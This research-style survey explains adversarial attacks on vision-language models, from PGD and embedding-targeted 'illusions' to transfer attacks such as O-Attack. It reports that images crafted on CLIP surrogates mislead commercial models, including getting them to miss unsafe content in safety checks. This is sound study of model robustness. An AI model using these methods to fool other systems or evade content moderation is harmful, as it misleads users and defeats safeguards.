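For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With k classes, two thresholds connect the loss to the answer:

If the loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class's probability p is above one half, so it has the highest probability. If the loss is above log k, where k is the number of classes, p is below 1/k, so some other class must have a higher probability.

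For ten classes, log k is about 2.30, so an attack that pushes the loss past 2.30 has certainly changed the answer to one that is wrong for the original picture. Between the two thresholds, the answer depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

An altered input has reached the error zone only if its original label is still correct. In the earlier example, grey patches are light from 0.50 upwards, but the model's threshold is 0.47. For a light patch of 0.51, the loss rises as the patch gets darker. If the attacker darkens it to 0.46, the model classifies it as dark. The loss is high because it is still calculated from the original label, but the patch is now dark, so the model's classification is correct.

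The gradient steps in PGD search for a picture on which the model's answer differs from the original label, and the return to the allowed region is meant to keep that label correct. Failing to find such a picture is only weak evidence that none exists, because the gradient describes the loss only near the current picture.

### Aiming at an embedding

A dual encoder such as CLIP has no fixed list of classes, and a text-generating model can give many correct answers, so attackers often define their objective on the embedding. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels combines how the objective changes with the embedding and how the embedding changes with the pixels. The attacker can compute both from the encoder alone and then run PGD as before.

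The simplest objective pushes the embedding of the altered picture, E(x′), away from the original E(x). That makes it unlike the original but doesn't determine what it will be like. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, use captions to guide the change. They collect the embeddings ω₁, …, ωₘ of many captions, some of which fit the picture, and maximise the loss of choosing a fitting one. If only caption 1 fits, the objective pushes the picture's embedding in the direction

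−ω₁ + p₁ω₁ + p₂ω₂ + … + pₘωₘ

where pₖ is the share of the matching probability that caption k currently gets, based on the product E(x′)·ωₖ.

Suppose a picture of an ostrich has products of 5 with "an ostrich", 4 with "an emu" and 0 with "a bus". The shares are then about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The attack pushes the embedding away from the ostrich caption with a weight of 0.27 and towards the emu caption with almost the same weight, while the bus caption has little effect. An untargeted attack therefore tends to end at the nearest wrong description. Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of guidance on CIFAR-10, using the average embedding of each class in place of captions, and found that it lowered accuracy more than simply pushing the embedding away from the original.

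In a targeted attack, the attacker pulls the embedding towards a chosen point y instead:

minimise 1 − cos(E(x′), E(y))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The target can be another picture, like the elephant in the ostrich example. It can also be a sentence or a sound if the encoder places those in the same space as pictures.

### One altered input, many wrong answers

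In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) call an input an illusion if it looks or sounds like the original to a person but has an embedding close to that of a target from another modality. They used PGD to make illusions for ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two systems that embed pictures, text and sound in one space. In the main test, they gave each of 100 ImageNet pictures a random target label, such as "A photo of a" followed by the name of another object. The attack succeeded if the altered picture's embedding was closer to that label's embedding than to any other label's.

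| Largest change per pixel value | ImageBind, success | ImageBind, cosine with target | AudioCLIP, success | AudioCLIP, cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

A change of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary image file can store. The altered pictures also matched their false labels better than unaltered pictures match their true ones. Unaltered pictures had an average cosine similarity to their own labels of only 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP, and the closest label was correct for 67% and 27% of them, respectively. Contrastive training only has to place the right caption closer to a picture than the other captions in the batch, so it leaves a large gap between the picture and its caption, where an attacker can place an altered picture.

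One illusion can mislead many systems because, as with the altered ostrich picture, whatever developers build on top of the encoder receives only the embedding. This second stage might classify pictures, search a collection, write a description or generate a new picture. The attacker doesn't need to know which, and the second stage may not exist yet when the attacker makes the illusion. The second stage also doesn't have to accept the kind of input the attacker used as a target. For example, an app that describes photographs aloud takes no text, but an attacker can still alter a photograph so that its embedding is close to that of a chosen sentence.

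Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested this on systems they had not optimised their attack against. BindDiffusion generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. When they gave it the embeddings of illusions made at 16/255, a separate image classifier assigned 64% of the generated pictures to the target label. The classifier gave the correct label to only 42% of pictures generated from ordinary embeddings, so the failures may be due partly to the generator. It still labelled 77% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 85% before the attack. The change was therefore mostly specific to the attacked encoder, and the photographs still showed the same things.

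In another test, they altered thermal pictures of street scenes to match the text "A criminal with a gun" and had PandaGPT, a text-generating model built on ImageBind, describe them. GPT-4o judged that 68% of the descriptions mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the original pictures. (The figure in the paper's text is 64%.) The attack also worked on all 100 audio clips, which reached their target labels in ImageBind with a perturbation of 0.05, although its developers had not trained it on pairs of sound and text.

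These results use the exact target phrase for matching, which makes the attack look more general than it is. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) crafted a picture to match "A photo of an elephant". It ranked first in a search for that phrase but much lower for "A walking elephant", and it also failed in classification when the label was "A huge elephant". An attacker who wants a picture to appear in other people's searches rarely knows their exact words. Targeting an elephant picture instead of a phrase doesn't easily solve this, because they found that such attacks do poorly at matching pictures with text.

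They also found that the embeddings of illusions lie far from those of ordinary inputs. Pictures and captions occupy separate regions of the shared space, so a picture altered to match a caption's embedding ends up where pictures do not normally lie. Four standard outlier-detection methods ranked the illusions as more unusual than almost all of 100 ordinary inputs. The second stage of a system might therefore respond unpredictably to them, but in the tests with generated pictures and text, the output often still reflected the target.

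### Changing words

Gradient steps do not carry over directly to text. A pixel value of 120 can become 121, but nothing lies one small step from "dog" on the way to "cat". Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, outline the usual method, which repeats two steps:

1. Find the word that matters most to the model, for example by hiding each word in turn and measuring how much the output changes, or by using the gradient.
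2. Try replacements for that word and keep one that moves the output in the desired direction.

The replacements can be misspellings, words with similar embeddings, or words that a language model predicts in that position. BERT-Attack, which produced several of the results below, gets its replacements from the language model BERT. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so its suggestions usually read naturally.

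An attacker has far fewer options when changing a caption than when changing a picture. If a caption has ten words and each word has ten candidate replacements, replacing one word gives 100 possible captions. In a picture with 150,528 values, limiting the change to each value to 2/255 still allows five settings per value. This helps explain why attacks on text alone are often weaker.

Replacing a word can also change the correct answer. Suppose the caption is "The ostrich stands in a dry field", and the model has to decide whether the picture supports it. The answer is still yes if "dry" becomes "parched", or if "ostrich" becomes the less specific "bird". If "ostrich" becomes "emu", the caption is false, and a model that answers no is right. All three words fit the sentence, so a language model may produce any of them as a replacement.

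The selection in the second step makes this problem worse. An attacker who keeps the replacement that moves the embedding furthest tends to pick words that change the meaning, because a good encoder's embeddings move most when the meaning changes. Limiting the attack to one word doesn't prevent this. Questions are even more sensitive: changing "What colour is the dog?" to "What colour is the cat?" can change the answer completely. Zheng and colleagues cite the risk of distorting meaning as one reason to focus on pictures. A study of text attacks therefore needs people, or at least a separate check, to confirm that the original answer still holds. Ahn and colleagues' false captions have the opposite requirement, since each rewrite must make the caption false while the model still accepts it.

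### Changing the picture and the text together

An early study of combined attacks used the Hateful Memes Challenge, in which a model has to decide whether a picture with text on it is hateful. The answer often depends on the combination, because the same sentence can be harmless over one picture and an insult over another. Evtimov and colleagues attacked models that were right about 60 to 70% of the time and counted how many of their correct answers became wrong.

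An attacker with full access to a model could reverse 98% of its correct answers by changing only the picture. With partial access, image attacks succeeded in about 45% of cases on average. Some of these attackers could train a similar model on the same data, and others had only the publicly available part of the model that extracts features from pictures. The second group altered a hateful meme's picture so that its features became more like those of a harmless one, which is an early form of the targeted attack on embeddings.

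For text, the researchers added emojis and typos, split words, and swapped letters for similar-looking symbols, but did not substitute words. The strongest of these attacks succeeded in up to 30% of cases on average. When attackers with access only to the training data changed both inputs, they fooled the worst-affected model in 73% of cases.

These figures are not directly comparable because the 73% is for one model, while the 45% and 30% are averages over several. The 30% also comes from stronger text attacks than the 73% does. When attackers had access only to the data, text attacks succeeded in 16 to 19% of cases and image attacks in 44%. If the two succeeded independently, and either was enough to flip an answer, using both would fool an average model about 54% of the time. The worst-affected model did not stand out when only one input was attacked, so its 73% suggests that the two changes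 reinforced each other. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier.

Changes to the picture and the text can also work against each other. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) describes this for models that combine the two into one joint embedding. Suppose changing the text moves the embedding by a distance of 1, and changing the picture moves it by 2. If the two movements are 60 degrees apart, together they move it by about 2.6. If they are 150 degrees apart, they move it by only about 1.2, less than changing the picture alone.

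Their method, Co-Attack, coordinates the two. It changes the text first, because words are harder to optimise, and then adjusts the picture with the new text in place. With xᵢ for the picture, xₜ for the text and E for the joint embedding, the picture step maximises

D(E(xᵢ′, xₜ′), E(xᵢ, xₜ′)) + α · D(E(xᵢ′, xₜ′), E(xᵢ, xₜ))

where D measures how different two embeddings are. The first term rewards a change to the picture that has a large effect alongside the new text. The second rewards a large total distance from the original pair, so it penalises a picture change that undoes the text change. Zhang, Yi and Sang set α to 3. For CLIP, which has no joint embedding, they push the picture's embedding away from both its original position and the altered caption.

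Co-Attack was tested on visual entailment, the task of deciding whether a picture supports a sentence. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and alter one word or word fragment in the sentence. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against two models, ALBEF and TCL.

| What the attacker changed | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Both, without coordination | 70.6% | 66.5% |
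| Both, with Co-Attack | 79.3% | 76.4% |

The uncoordinated attack did worse than changing the picture alone, as expected from the geometry. The coordinated attack did better than changing the picture alone, but only by 2 to 4 points. The picture supported every test sentence, so a replacement that made a sentence false would also have counted as a success.

In caption retrieval with CLIP, the benefit was clearer. On Flickr30K, changing the picture alone kept the right caption from coming first in 56.2% of cases. Changing both picture and text without coordination did so in 64.0%, and Co-Attack in 73.8%. Sun and colleagues' retrieval test had a similar pattern. But for ALBEF on MSCOCO, another collection of captioned photographs, the uncoordinated attack did slightly better, succeeding in 60.5% of cases compared with 58.8% for Co-Attack.

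Co-Attack works with one caption at a time, but a picture usually has several that fit. Pushing an ostrich picture away from "an ostrich in a field" may leave it close to "a large bird on dry grass", or even move it closer. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, therefore use a whole set of captions:

1. Alter each caption so that its embedding moves away from the original picture.
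2. Alter the picture so that its embedding moves away from all the altered captions. Do this for several resized copies of the picture at once, so that the change does not depend on one exact size.
3. Alter the caption again, this time to move it away from the altered picture.

Against ALBEF on Flickr30K, this attack succeeded in 97.2% of cases, compared with 80.6% for Co-Attack and 74.6% for separate attacks on picture and text. Lu and colleagues designed it mainly to produce inputs that also work on other models, but the larger set of captions clearly helped on the attacked model too. *VLATTACK* (2023) describes another method, which alternates between searching for changes to the picture and changes to the text. In tests on five models and six tasks, it did better than earlier attacks that changed one or both inputs.

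Whether the text adds much depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues compared several attacks by the model's accuracy after each one. In this comparison, their guided picture attack uses the weights of the model's final answer layer instead of caption embeddings.

| Task | No attack | Text only | Guided picture attack | Co-Attack | Guided picture attack plus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual entailment | 79.9% | 55.1% | 5.7% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
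| Answering questions about a picture | 75.8% | 45.5% | 48.7% | 36.9% | 35.5% |
| Finding a described object | 58.4% | 49.2% | 36.5% | 36.6% | 34.1% |
| Visual reasoning | 83.5% | 69.6% | 0.9% | 54.8% | 0.5% |

In visual entailment the model chooses among three answers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The picture attack cut accuracy to 5.7%, so it steered the model towards wrong answers rather than just making its answers random. Adding text made little difference on this task.

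For questions about a picture, changing the text alone lowered the score more than the guided picture attack did, and changing both lowered it the most. This is also the task in which changing a word is most likely to change the correct answer. The dataset has answers only to the original questions, so a model that correctly answers an altered question can still be marked wrong. Some of the drop from 75.8% to 45.5% may therefore not come from model errors. The drop to 48.7% from changing only the picture does not have this problem.

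## How do misleading inputs carry over to models that cannot be inspected?

Gradient steps require a model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their commercial models. An attacker can still send such a model queries and learn from its replies. If the model contains a publicly available encoder, the attacker can craft the input using only that encoder. Otherwise, the attacker can craft the input on other models, called surrogates, and hope that it also misleads the target.

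### Learning from the model's replies

In a query attack, the attacker estimates the gradient from outside. The attacker adds a little random noise η to the picture x, submits both versions and compares the two losses:

estimate = [L(x + η) − L(x)] / ‖η‖ × η / ‖η‖

Here ‖η‖ is the length of the noise. The estimate points along the noise if the noise raised the loss, and the opposite way if it lowered the loss. A single estimate carries almost no information about the gradient, but the average of many approaches the gradient's direction.

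The difficulty is that this takes many queries. In the simple dog-and-cat model with 150,528 weights of equal size, an attacker who can read the weights can lower the dog picture's score of 2 by 4.72 with a budget of 8/255. An attacker who averages 1,000 random probes gets the sign right for only about 53% of the weights, which lowers the score by about 0.3. Bringing the score below zero takes about 47,000 probes. Practical methods need far fewer, for example by changing blocks of pixels together, but they still need many queries for each picture.

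A commercial chatbot usually returns only text, so the attacker may not have a loss to compare. The attacker can instead start from a picture that already gets the wrong answer and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping a step only if the answer stays wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, consider query attacks often impractical for large models because every reply takes time and costs money.

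Some attacks that their developers present as query-only need more access than that. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, use the estimate above to find one image perturbation and one text perturbation that work on many inputs. Their loss is based on the probability that the model gives to a chosen answer, and they change the text's embedding instead of its words. An ordinary chat page doesn't let users see that probability or change the embedding. Their success rates are also doubtful, because in many comparisons the rates of two methods differ by exactly the same amount on all four tasks.

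### Knowing only the encoder

Many developers keep most of a system secret but build it on an encoder that anyone can download. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CoGA*, study a grey-box attacker who has the encoders and knows nothing about the parts that come after them. This attacker uses PGD to alter the picture x so as to maximise

D(E(x′), E(x)) + α · D(E(x′), T(t))

where E and T are the image and text encoders, t is the caption, D measures how different two embeddings are, and α is a weight. The altered picture moves away from both the original picture and its caption. The attacker then produces several altered captions and picks one that is far from the altered picture but still close to the original caption, to keep its meaning as far as possible.

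With a budget of 8/255, the attack's success against the model ALBEF depended strongly on the task. It succeeded in 90.2% of cases on matching pictures with captions from Flickr30K, 66.9% on answering questions about pictures, 36.5% on visual entailment and 26.3% on finding a described object. Matching depends largely on comparing the picture and caption embeddings, which the attacker controls directly. In the other tasks, the embeddings pass through a fusion step that the attacker cannot see, which may correct or discard some of the change. The question-answering figure may be too high, since changing a word in a question can change its correct answer.

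An attacker who guesses the wrong encoder loses most of the attack's effect, at least with a method that isn't designed to work across encoders. Inputs built on a version of CLIP called ViT-B/16 succeeded against that version in 85.2% of cases on Flickr30K, but when Wu and colleagues tried the same inputs on four other versions of CLIP, the success rates were only 8.4% to 12.6%.

### Why does an input fitted to one model fail on another?

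PGD exploits anything that changes the loss, including peculiarities of the model it runs on. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 squares. ViT-B/32 uses squares twice as wide and gets only 49. Each of these covers four of the smaller squares, so much of the effect of a perturbation tuned to ViT-B/16 may cancel out. Two of the other versions in the test are an older type of network that does not cut the picture into squares.

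*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an altered picture must do two things to change another complete model's answer. It must affect that model's encoder, and the effect must survive the remaining parts of the model and reach the text. If half of the altered pictures affect the encoder, and half of those change the answer, only a quarter transfer.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues suspect that attacks fail to carry over because models rely on different parts of a picture. For each model, they found the 20% of squares that mattered most. They then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the area they shared by the total area that either used. The overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder, and 0.112 between LLaVA and the same CLIP encoder. The second figure is no better than chance, since two random selections of 20% would share about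 4% of the picture and cover 36% in total, an overlap of 0.11. Regions chosen for their match with a caption of the picture overlapped somewhat more with LLaVA's, at 0.223. Hiding those regions also removed more of the key words from models' captions than hiding random regions of the same total size.

They address this by putting more of the allowed change into the regions that match the caption. The average change per pixel stays fixed, but some pixels can change by more than the average, so the resulting images are not directly comparable with those made under a fixed limit for every pixel.

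But differences in attention cannot be the whole reason attacks fail to transfer. In tests by Nie and colleagues, inputs crafted on CLIP surrogates fooled LLaVA more often than any other model, with a success rate of 95.5%. They used a slightly later version of LLaVA, but it's hard to see how attacks could transfer this well if models had to attend to the same regions. The maps of important regions may also be a poor guide to what a model uses.

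Wang and colleagues give two other reasons, both concerning the attacker's objective. Many attackers use a single target picture, so the result depends on that picture's incidental details. They also compare embeddings only at the surrogate's last layer, where a good match may be weak evidence of how another model will process the picture.

### From AttackVLM to O-Attack

The attacks that now work on commercial models developed from AttackVLM, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker runs the targeted attack on embeddings on a surrogate model, then tries the resulting picture on other models. As a target, a photograph of people riding an elephant gives more visual guidance than a sentence does, but it also includes details specific to that photograph, such as the river, the light and the camera angle.

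M-Attack adds random crops. At every step, the attacker cuts out a random part of the altered picture, enlarges it and compares it with the target. A pattern that works only at one exact position or size no longer helps, because the next crop moves or stretches it. The attacker must also spread signs of the elephant over the whole picture, since almost any part may have to resemble the target. This helps against commercial systems, which may resize or crop a picture before the model receives it.

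M-Attack also uses several surrogates at once, which helps for a similar reason. Suppose the gradients of any two models have a cosine of c, because they share some direction and differ at random otherwise. The average gradient of M surrogates then has a cosine with the gradient of a new model of

c / √(c + (1 − c)/M)

For c = 0.1, this is 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.16 with three and 0.32 with very many. Averaging keeps the direction the surrogates share and cancels what is specific to each, but each further surrogate adds less. Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own method, which succeeded in 60.0% of cases with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four.

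FOA-Attack makes the target richer by comparing parts of the two pictures as well as the whole. Each picture has many local embeddings, one for each small square, and a technique called optimal transport finds the pairing of squares with the lowest total distance. Suppose squares A and B of the altered picture differ from squares C and D of the target as follows:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
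| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Pairing the squares by position, A with C and B with D, gives a total of 1.7, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 0.5. The attacker lowers this smaller total, so the elephant's features do not have to appear in the same places as in the target photograph.

Wang and colleagues enrich the target differently. They use an image generator to draw many pictures of the target sentence, keep those that match it best in the surrogate, and move the altered picture towards a weighted mixture of them. The generated pictures may show an elephant from different angles and against different backgrounds, so the elephant is what they have in common.

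O-Attack, the method Nie and colleagues used to produce the ostrich picture, is based on the observation that layers before the last can also be useful. They compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether pictures whose embeddings are close together in one model also have embeddings that are close together in another. It equals 1 if one set of embeddings is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Several late layers matched images with text at least as well as the last layers did. Some late layers of a CLIP surrogate also resembled layers of InternVL-3.5, which they later attacked, more than the two models' last layers resembled each other.

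O-Attack therefore matches the altered picture to the target in many late layers at once, using captions as well as pictures. At each step, it also switches off random parts of the surrogates, a technique called dropout, and it gradually widens the range of how much it may switch off. Each step then uses slightly different versions of the three surrogates the attacker has downloaded.

The last part of the method rewards agreement among the surrogates. Instead of the average match with the target, the attacker maximises

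average match − λ × variance of the matches

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose one perturbation gives matches of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 on three surrogates, and another gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66. The averages are 0.70 and 0.68, so an attacker who looks only at the average prefers the uneven one. Its variance is 0.08, however, and with λ = 1 its score falls to 0.62, while the even one stays at 0.68. An input that already fails on one of three surrogates is a poor bet against a fourth model.

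Nie and colleagues prove that this objective limits how badly the attack can do on a new model if that model behaves roughly like a reweighted mixture of the surrogates. They add that a given commercial model is not guaranteed to behave this way. Their tests on six commercial models support the separate ideas. Rewarding agreement without the other additions scored 59.8%, compared with 39.7% for M-Attack and 81.4% for the full method. Removing dropout from the full method lowered its score to 71.2%, and removing the captions instead lowered it to 64.2%.

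### How often does O-Attack fool commercial models?

Nie and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen photograph from MSCOCO. They used three versions of CLIP as surrogates and a budget of 16/255. Each picture took about four minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card. An attack again counted as a success if a language model rated the caption similarity above 0.5. The table compares O-Attack with earlier methods. Chain of Attack (COA) uses a single surrogate, M-Attack-V2 compares several crops at each step, and MPCAttack adds surrogates with other kinds of training.

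| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| M-Attack | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| MPCAttack | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 64.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| O-Attack | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 77.1% |

O-Attack's pictures transferred to every model tested, though not equally well. Its rates on the ten models ranged from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok. On 14 other widely used models, the average was 81.7% and the lowest was 49.2%, for ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

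In the table, "Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Gemini model, so the 80.9% may not hold for larger Gemini models. At least four of the ten "commercial" models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have openly published parameters, though the attack did not use them.

With smaller budgets, success fell considerably:

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of six models |
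|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52% | 40% | 53% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 64% | 63% | 67% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

The individual rates at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests they come from about 100 pictures instead of 1,000. With 100 pictures, chance can easily move a rate by ten percentage points in either direction, so the order of the three named models at 8/255 means little. The average of 47.7% is more reliable, and the fall from 81.4% is far too large to be sampling error.

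A separate test asked six models questions about 300 photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the original pictures to 16.1% on the altered ones. This is more direct evidence of misleading, because it counts any wrong answer about the original picture and does not depend on a language model's comparison of two captions. Accuracy on the original pictures was already low, only 45.2% for Claude. The questions were simple, so the marking may have rejected some correct answers for their wording, but strict marking alone would not explain such a large drop on the altered pictures.

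The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were still easy to mislead in smaller tests by Nie and colleagues. O-Attack succeeded in 64% of cases against GPT-5.5 when the model answered without extended reasoning, compared with 77.2% against GPT-5.4. In another test, each model had to say whether a picture contained a given kind of unsafe content, such as violence. The share of unsafe pictures recognised fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models' explanations described harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall.

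### How far can the success rates be trusted?

The threshold of 0.5 is lenient. O-Attack's average similarity on the ten models was 0.648, which falls in the judge's range for captions that share a subject but miss details. As Nie and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9, the success rate fell steadily and came close to zero for many models. O-Attack can therefore usually make a model name the target's main subject, but it seldom makes the model describe the target as it would if shown the real photograph.

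In another respect, the measure is too strict, because it counts only descriptions of the target and leaves out other false descriptions. In one example, the target was a marina, and Gemma 3 described a busy street with buses and Chinese shop signs. The judge should count this as a failure for the attacker, even though the user still got a description of the wrong scene. The share of altered pictures that produce some false description is probably higher than 77.1%.

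The study does not appear to check the automated judge's scores against human ones, but the weak attacks offer a partial check. If the judge often gave high scores to unrelated captions, COA would succeed by accident fairly often, but it succeeded in only 0.6% of cases. The judge can therefore distinguish captions of different scenes. It is less clear how well it scores mixed captions, such as the one in which sheep look out of a truck with a boat on top.

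Visibility is a larger gap, because Nie and colleagues did not ask people whether they noticed the changes. Wu and colleagues use a rule of thumb based on the signal-to-noise ratio of the picture:

ratio in decibels = −20 × log₁₀(typical change per value)

In one paper, altered pictures with a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels count as visually indistinguishable from the original, and the paper's own pictures at 8/255 reach about 34. O-Attack's typical change at 16/255 is 0.0427 of the brightness range. If that published figure is a root-mean-square change, the ratio is 27.4 decibels, below the limit. At 8/255 it is 32.1. O-Attack therefore meets the rule at 8/255, where its success rate is 47.7%, but not at 16/255, where the rate is 81.4%. The rule is crude, and noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass, so a test with people would be much better evidence.

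The researchers were testing their own method, and the settings behind the headline figures were the ones that did best when they compared several on the same six commercial models. For dropout, the chosen schedule reached 81.4%, while the alternatives reached 72.7% to 75.8%. If they chose the settings this way, the headline rate is somewhat inflated, and the rival methods, run in their original form, had no such advantage. They have published their code and the exact names of the models, so other teams can repeat the test, although a company may change a model without changing its name. Their results for the rival methods M-Attack and FOA-Attack are more independent, since they had no reason to make those methods look good. These older methods still fooled the ten models in 36.2% and 44.0% of cases, respectively, so there is little doubt that pictures built on CLIP transfer to commercial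 models.

The 36.2% for M-Attack is far below the "over 90% success rate" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 that its developers reported in their paper's title. Newer models may be harder to fool, but the two figures may also measure different things. Nie and colleagues cite FOA-Attack and MPCAttack for the similarity threshold of 0.5, but not M-Attack. If M-Attack's developers accepted a lower similarity, part of the gap comes from the definition of success. M-Attack also reached only 73.9% on LLaVA v1.6, an older open model on which every serious attack in the comparison did well, which suggests that newer models being harder to fool does not explain the whole gap. These figures are not enough to separate the causes, because Nie and colleagues did not test the three models named in the M-Attack title.

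The drop therefore does not prove that models became more robust between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Even if they did, the gain did not last, because attacks also improved. With the same three surrogates and threshold, success against GPT-5.4 rose from 29.1% with M-Attack to 77.2% with O-Attack.

### Why do different models make the same mistake?

One explanation is shared training data. Developers of large models all use images and captions from the web. If the same faint patterns predict captions throughout that data, different models may learn to use them, and a perturbation made of such patterns would then work on all of these models. This fits the account of non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues, but shared data cannot be sufficient. The CLIP versions in the grey-box test very probably learned from the same 400 million image-caption pairs, yet an attack built on one of them succeeded on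 the others in only 8.4% to 12.6% of cases.

Similar design seems to matter too. ALBEF and TCL have the same types of image and text encoder. Inputs that Wu and colleagues built on ALBEF fooled TCL in 18.0% of visual-entailment cases, about two thirds of the 26.5% rate for inputs built on TCL itself. This is only one pair of models, however, and few companies disclose which encoders their commercial systems use, so the same comparison is not possible for GPT-5.4 or Claude.

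A third possibility is that models with different designs come to represent the world in similar ways. Some researchers argue that this happens as models grow larger. But *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that representations can be similar in two senses, and that the difference matters for attacks. It distinguishes attacks in data space, which change the input itself, from attacks in representation space, which change the numbers inside the model.

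Suppose two models reduce a picture to two numbers. The first stores "dog-likeness" in the first position, and the second stores it in the second position:

Model 1: numbers (2, 0), score = first number = 2
Model 2: numbers (0, 2), score = second number = 2

An attacker who can reach inside model 1 can lower its score to −1 by adding (−3, 0) to its internal numbers. The same addition turns model 2's numbers into (−3, 2) and leaves its score at 2. But a change to the picture that lowers its dog-likeness to −1 lowers both scores to −1, because the two models always compute the same score from the same picture.

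Gupta and colleagues prove this for any two models that compute the same function with representations related by an invertible linear transformation. A change to the input does exactly the same harm to both. If the representations of the second model are a randomly rotated copy of the first model's, a change to the representation is as likely to help as to harm, and with H dimensions the average size of its effect, compared with the effect on the first model, is about

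√(2 / πH)

With 768 dimensions, a common size, this is 0.03. The second model feels about 3% of the attack, in a random direction.

Their experiments with real networks agree with the theory. They trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Perturbations of the pixels worked almost as well on new networks as on the networks they were built for, while perturbations of the internal numbers mostly failed on new networks. Some attacks on the first layer did carry over, perhaps because the networks still differ little at that layer.

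They found the same with language models. They optimised strings of embeddings, placed before the prompt, to make a model misbehave. These strings rarely worked on independently developed models, but they did work on versions of one Llama model that had been further trained in different ways. The representations of those versions pointed in nearly the same directions, with cosines above 0.9, whereas the cosines between independent models were below 0.05. Some independent pairs still had a CKA as high as 0.99. CKA measures how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar, and it ignores rotation, so it can be high even when the representations are incompatible.

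O-Attack seems at first to fall between the two categories, since the attacker changes pixels but judges every change by embeddings. By the definition of Gupta and colleagues, it is a data-space attack, because the only thing that reaches the other model is a picture. The theory also explains why using embeddings as a guide does no harm. Suppose the encoder E₂ of the attacked model is a rotated copy of the surrogate's encoder E₁, and y is the target picture. Rotation leaves angles unchanged, so

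cos(E₂(x′), E₂(y)) = cos(E₁(x′), E₁(y))

If two encoders are rotated copies of each other, an ostrich picture that matches the elephant picture in one matches it equally well in the other. The attack only requires that the same pictures be similar in both encoders, which CKA measures, even if their positions differ. Real encoders are not rotated copies of each other, so the match is weaker in practice, and a high CKA on ordinary photographs does not guarantee the same similarities on altered ones.

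Another claim by Gupta and colleagues fits O-Attack's results less well. They argue that an image behaves like a change to the representation in models such as LLaVA, which attach an image encoder to a finished language model through an adapter. The adapter places images differently in each model, which they say is why earlier researchers could not transfer images that make a model break its rules. But O-Attack's images did transfer to models of this type, with success rates of 95.5% on LLaVA and 90.4% on InternVL 3.5.

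The goal of the attack probably explains the difference. An image that makes a model break its rules has to push the language model into unusual behaviour, and the inputs that do this may work with only one adapter. O-Attack moves a picture towards a photograph of an elephant, which all of these models have learned to describe. Once the encoder has mistaken the picture for an elephant, the adapter and the language model can process it as usual. This explanation is an inference, because no experiment has yet compared the two goals using the same surrogates and method.

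Not every change to the pixels transfers. The grey-box inputs mostly failed on other encoders, and COA, which aimed at a real target picture, succeeded in 0.6% of cases. The proof covers models that compute the same function, but two real encoders agree much better on ordinary photographs than on a pattern tuned to the quirks of one of them. Crops, dropout and several surrogates help because they remove such patterns and leave changes that affect many models in the same way.

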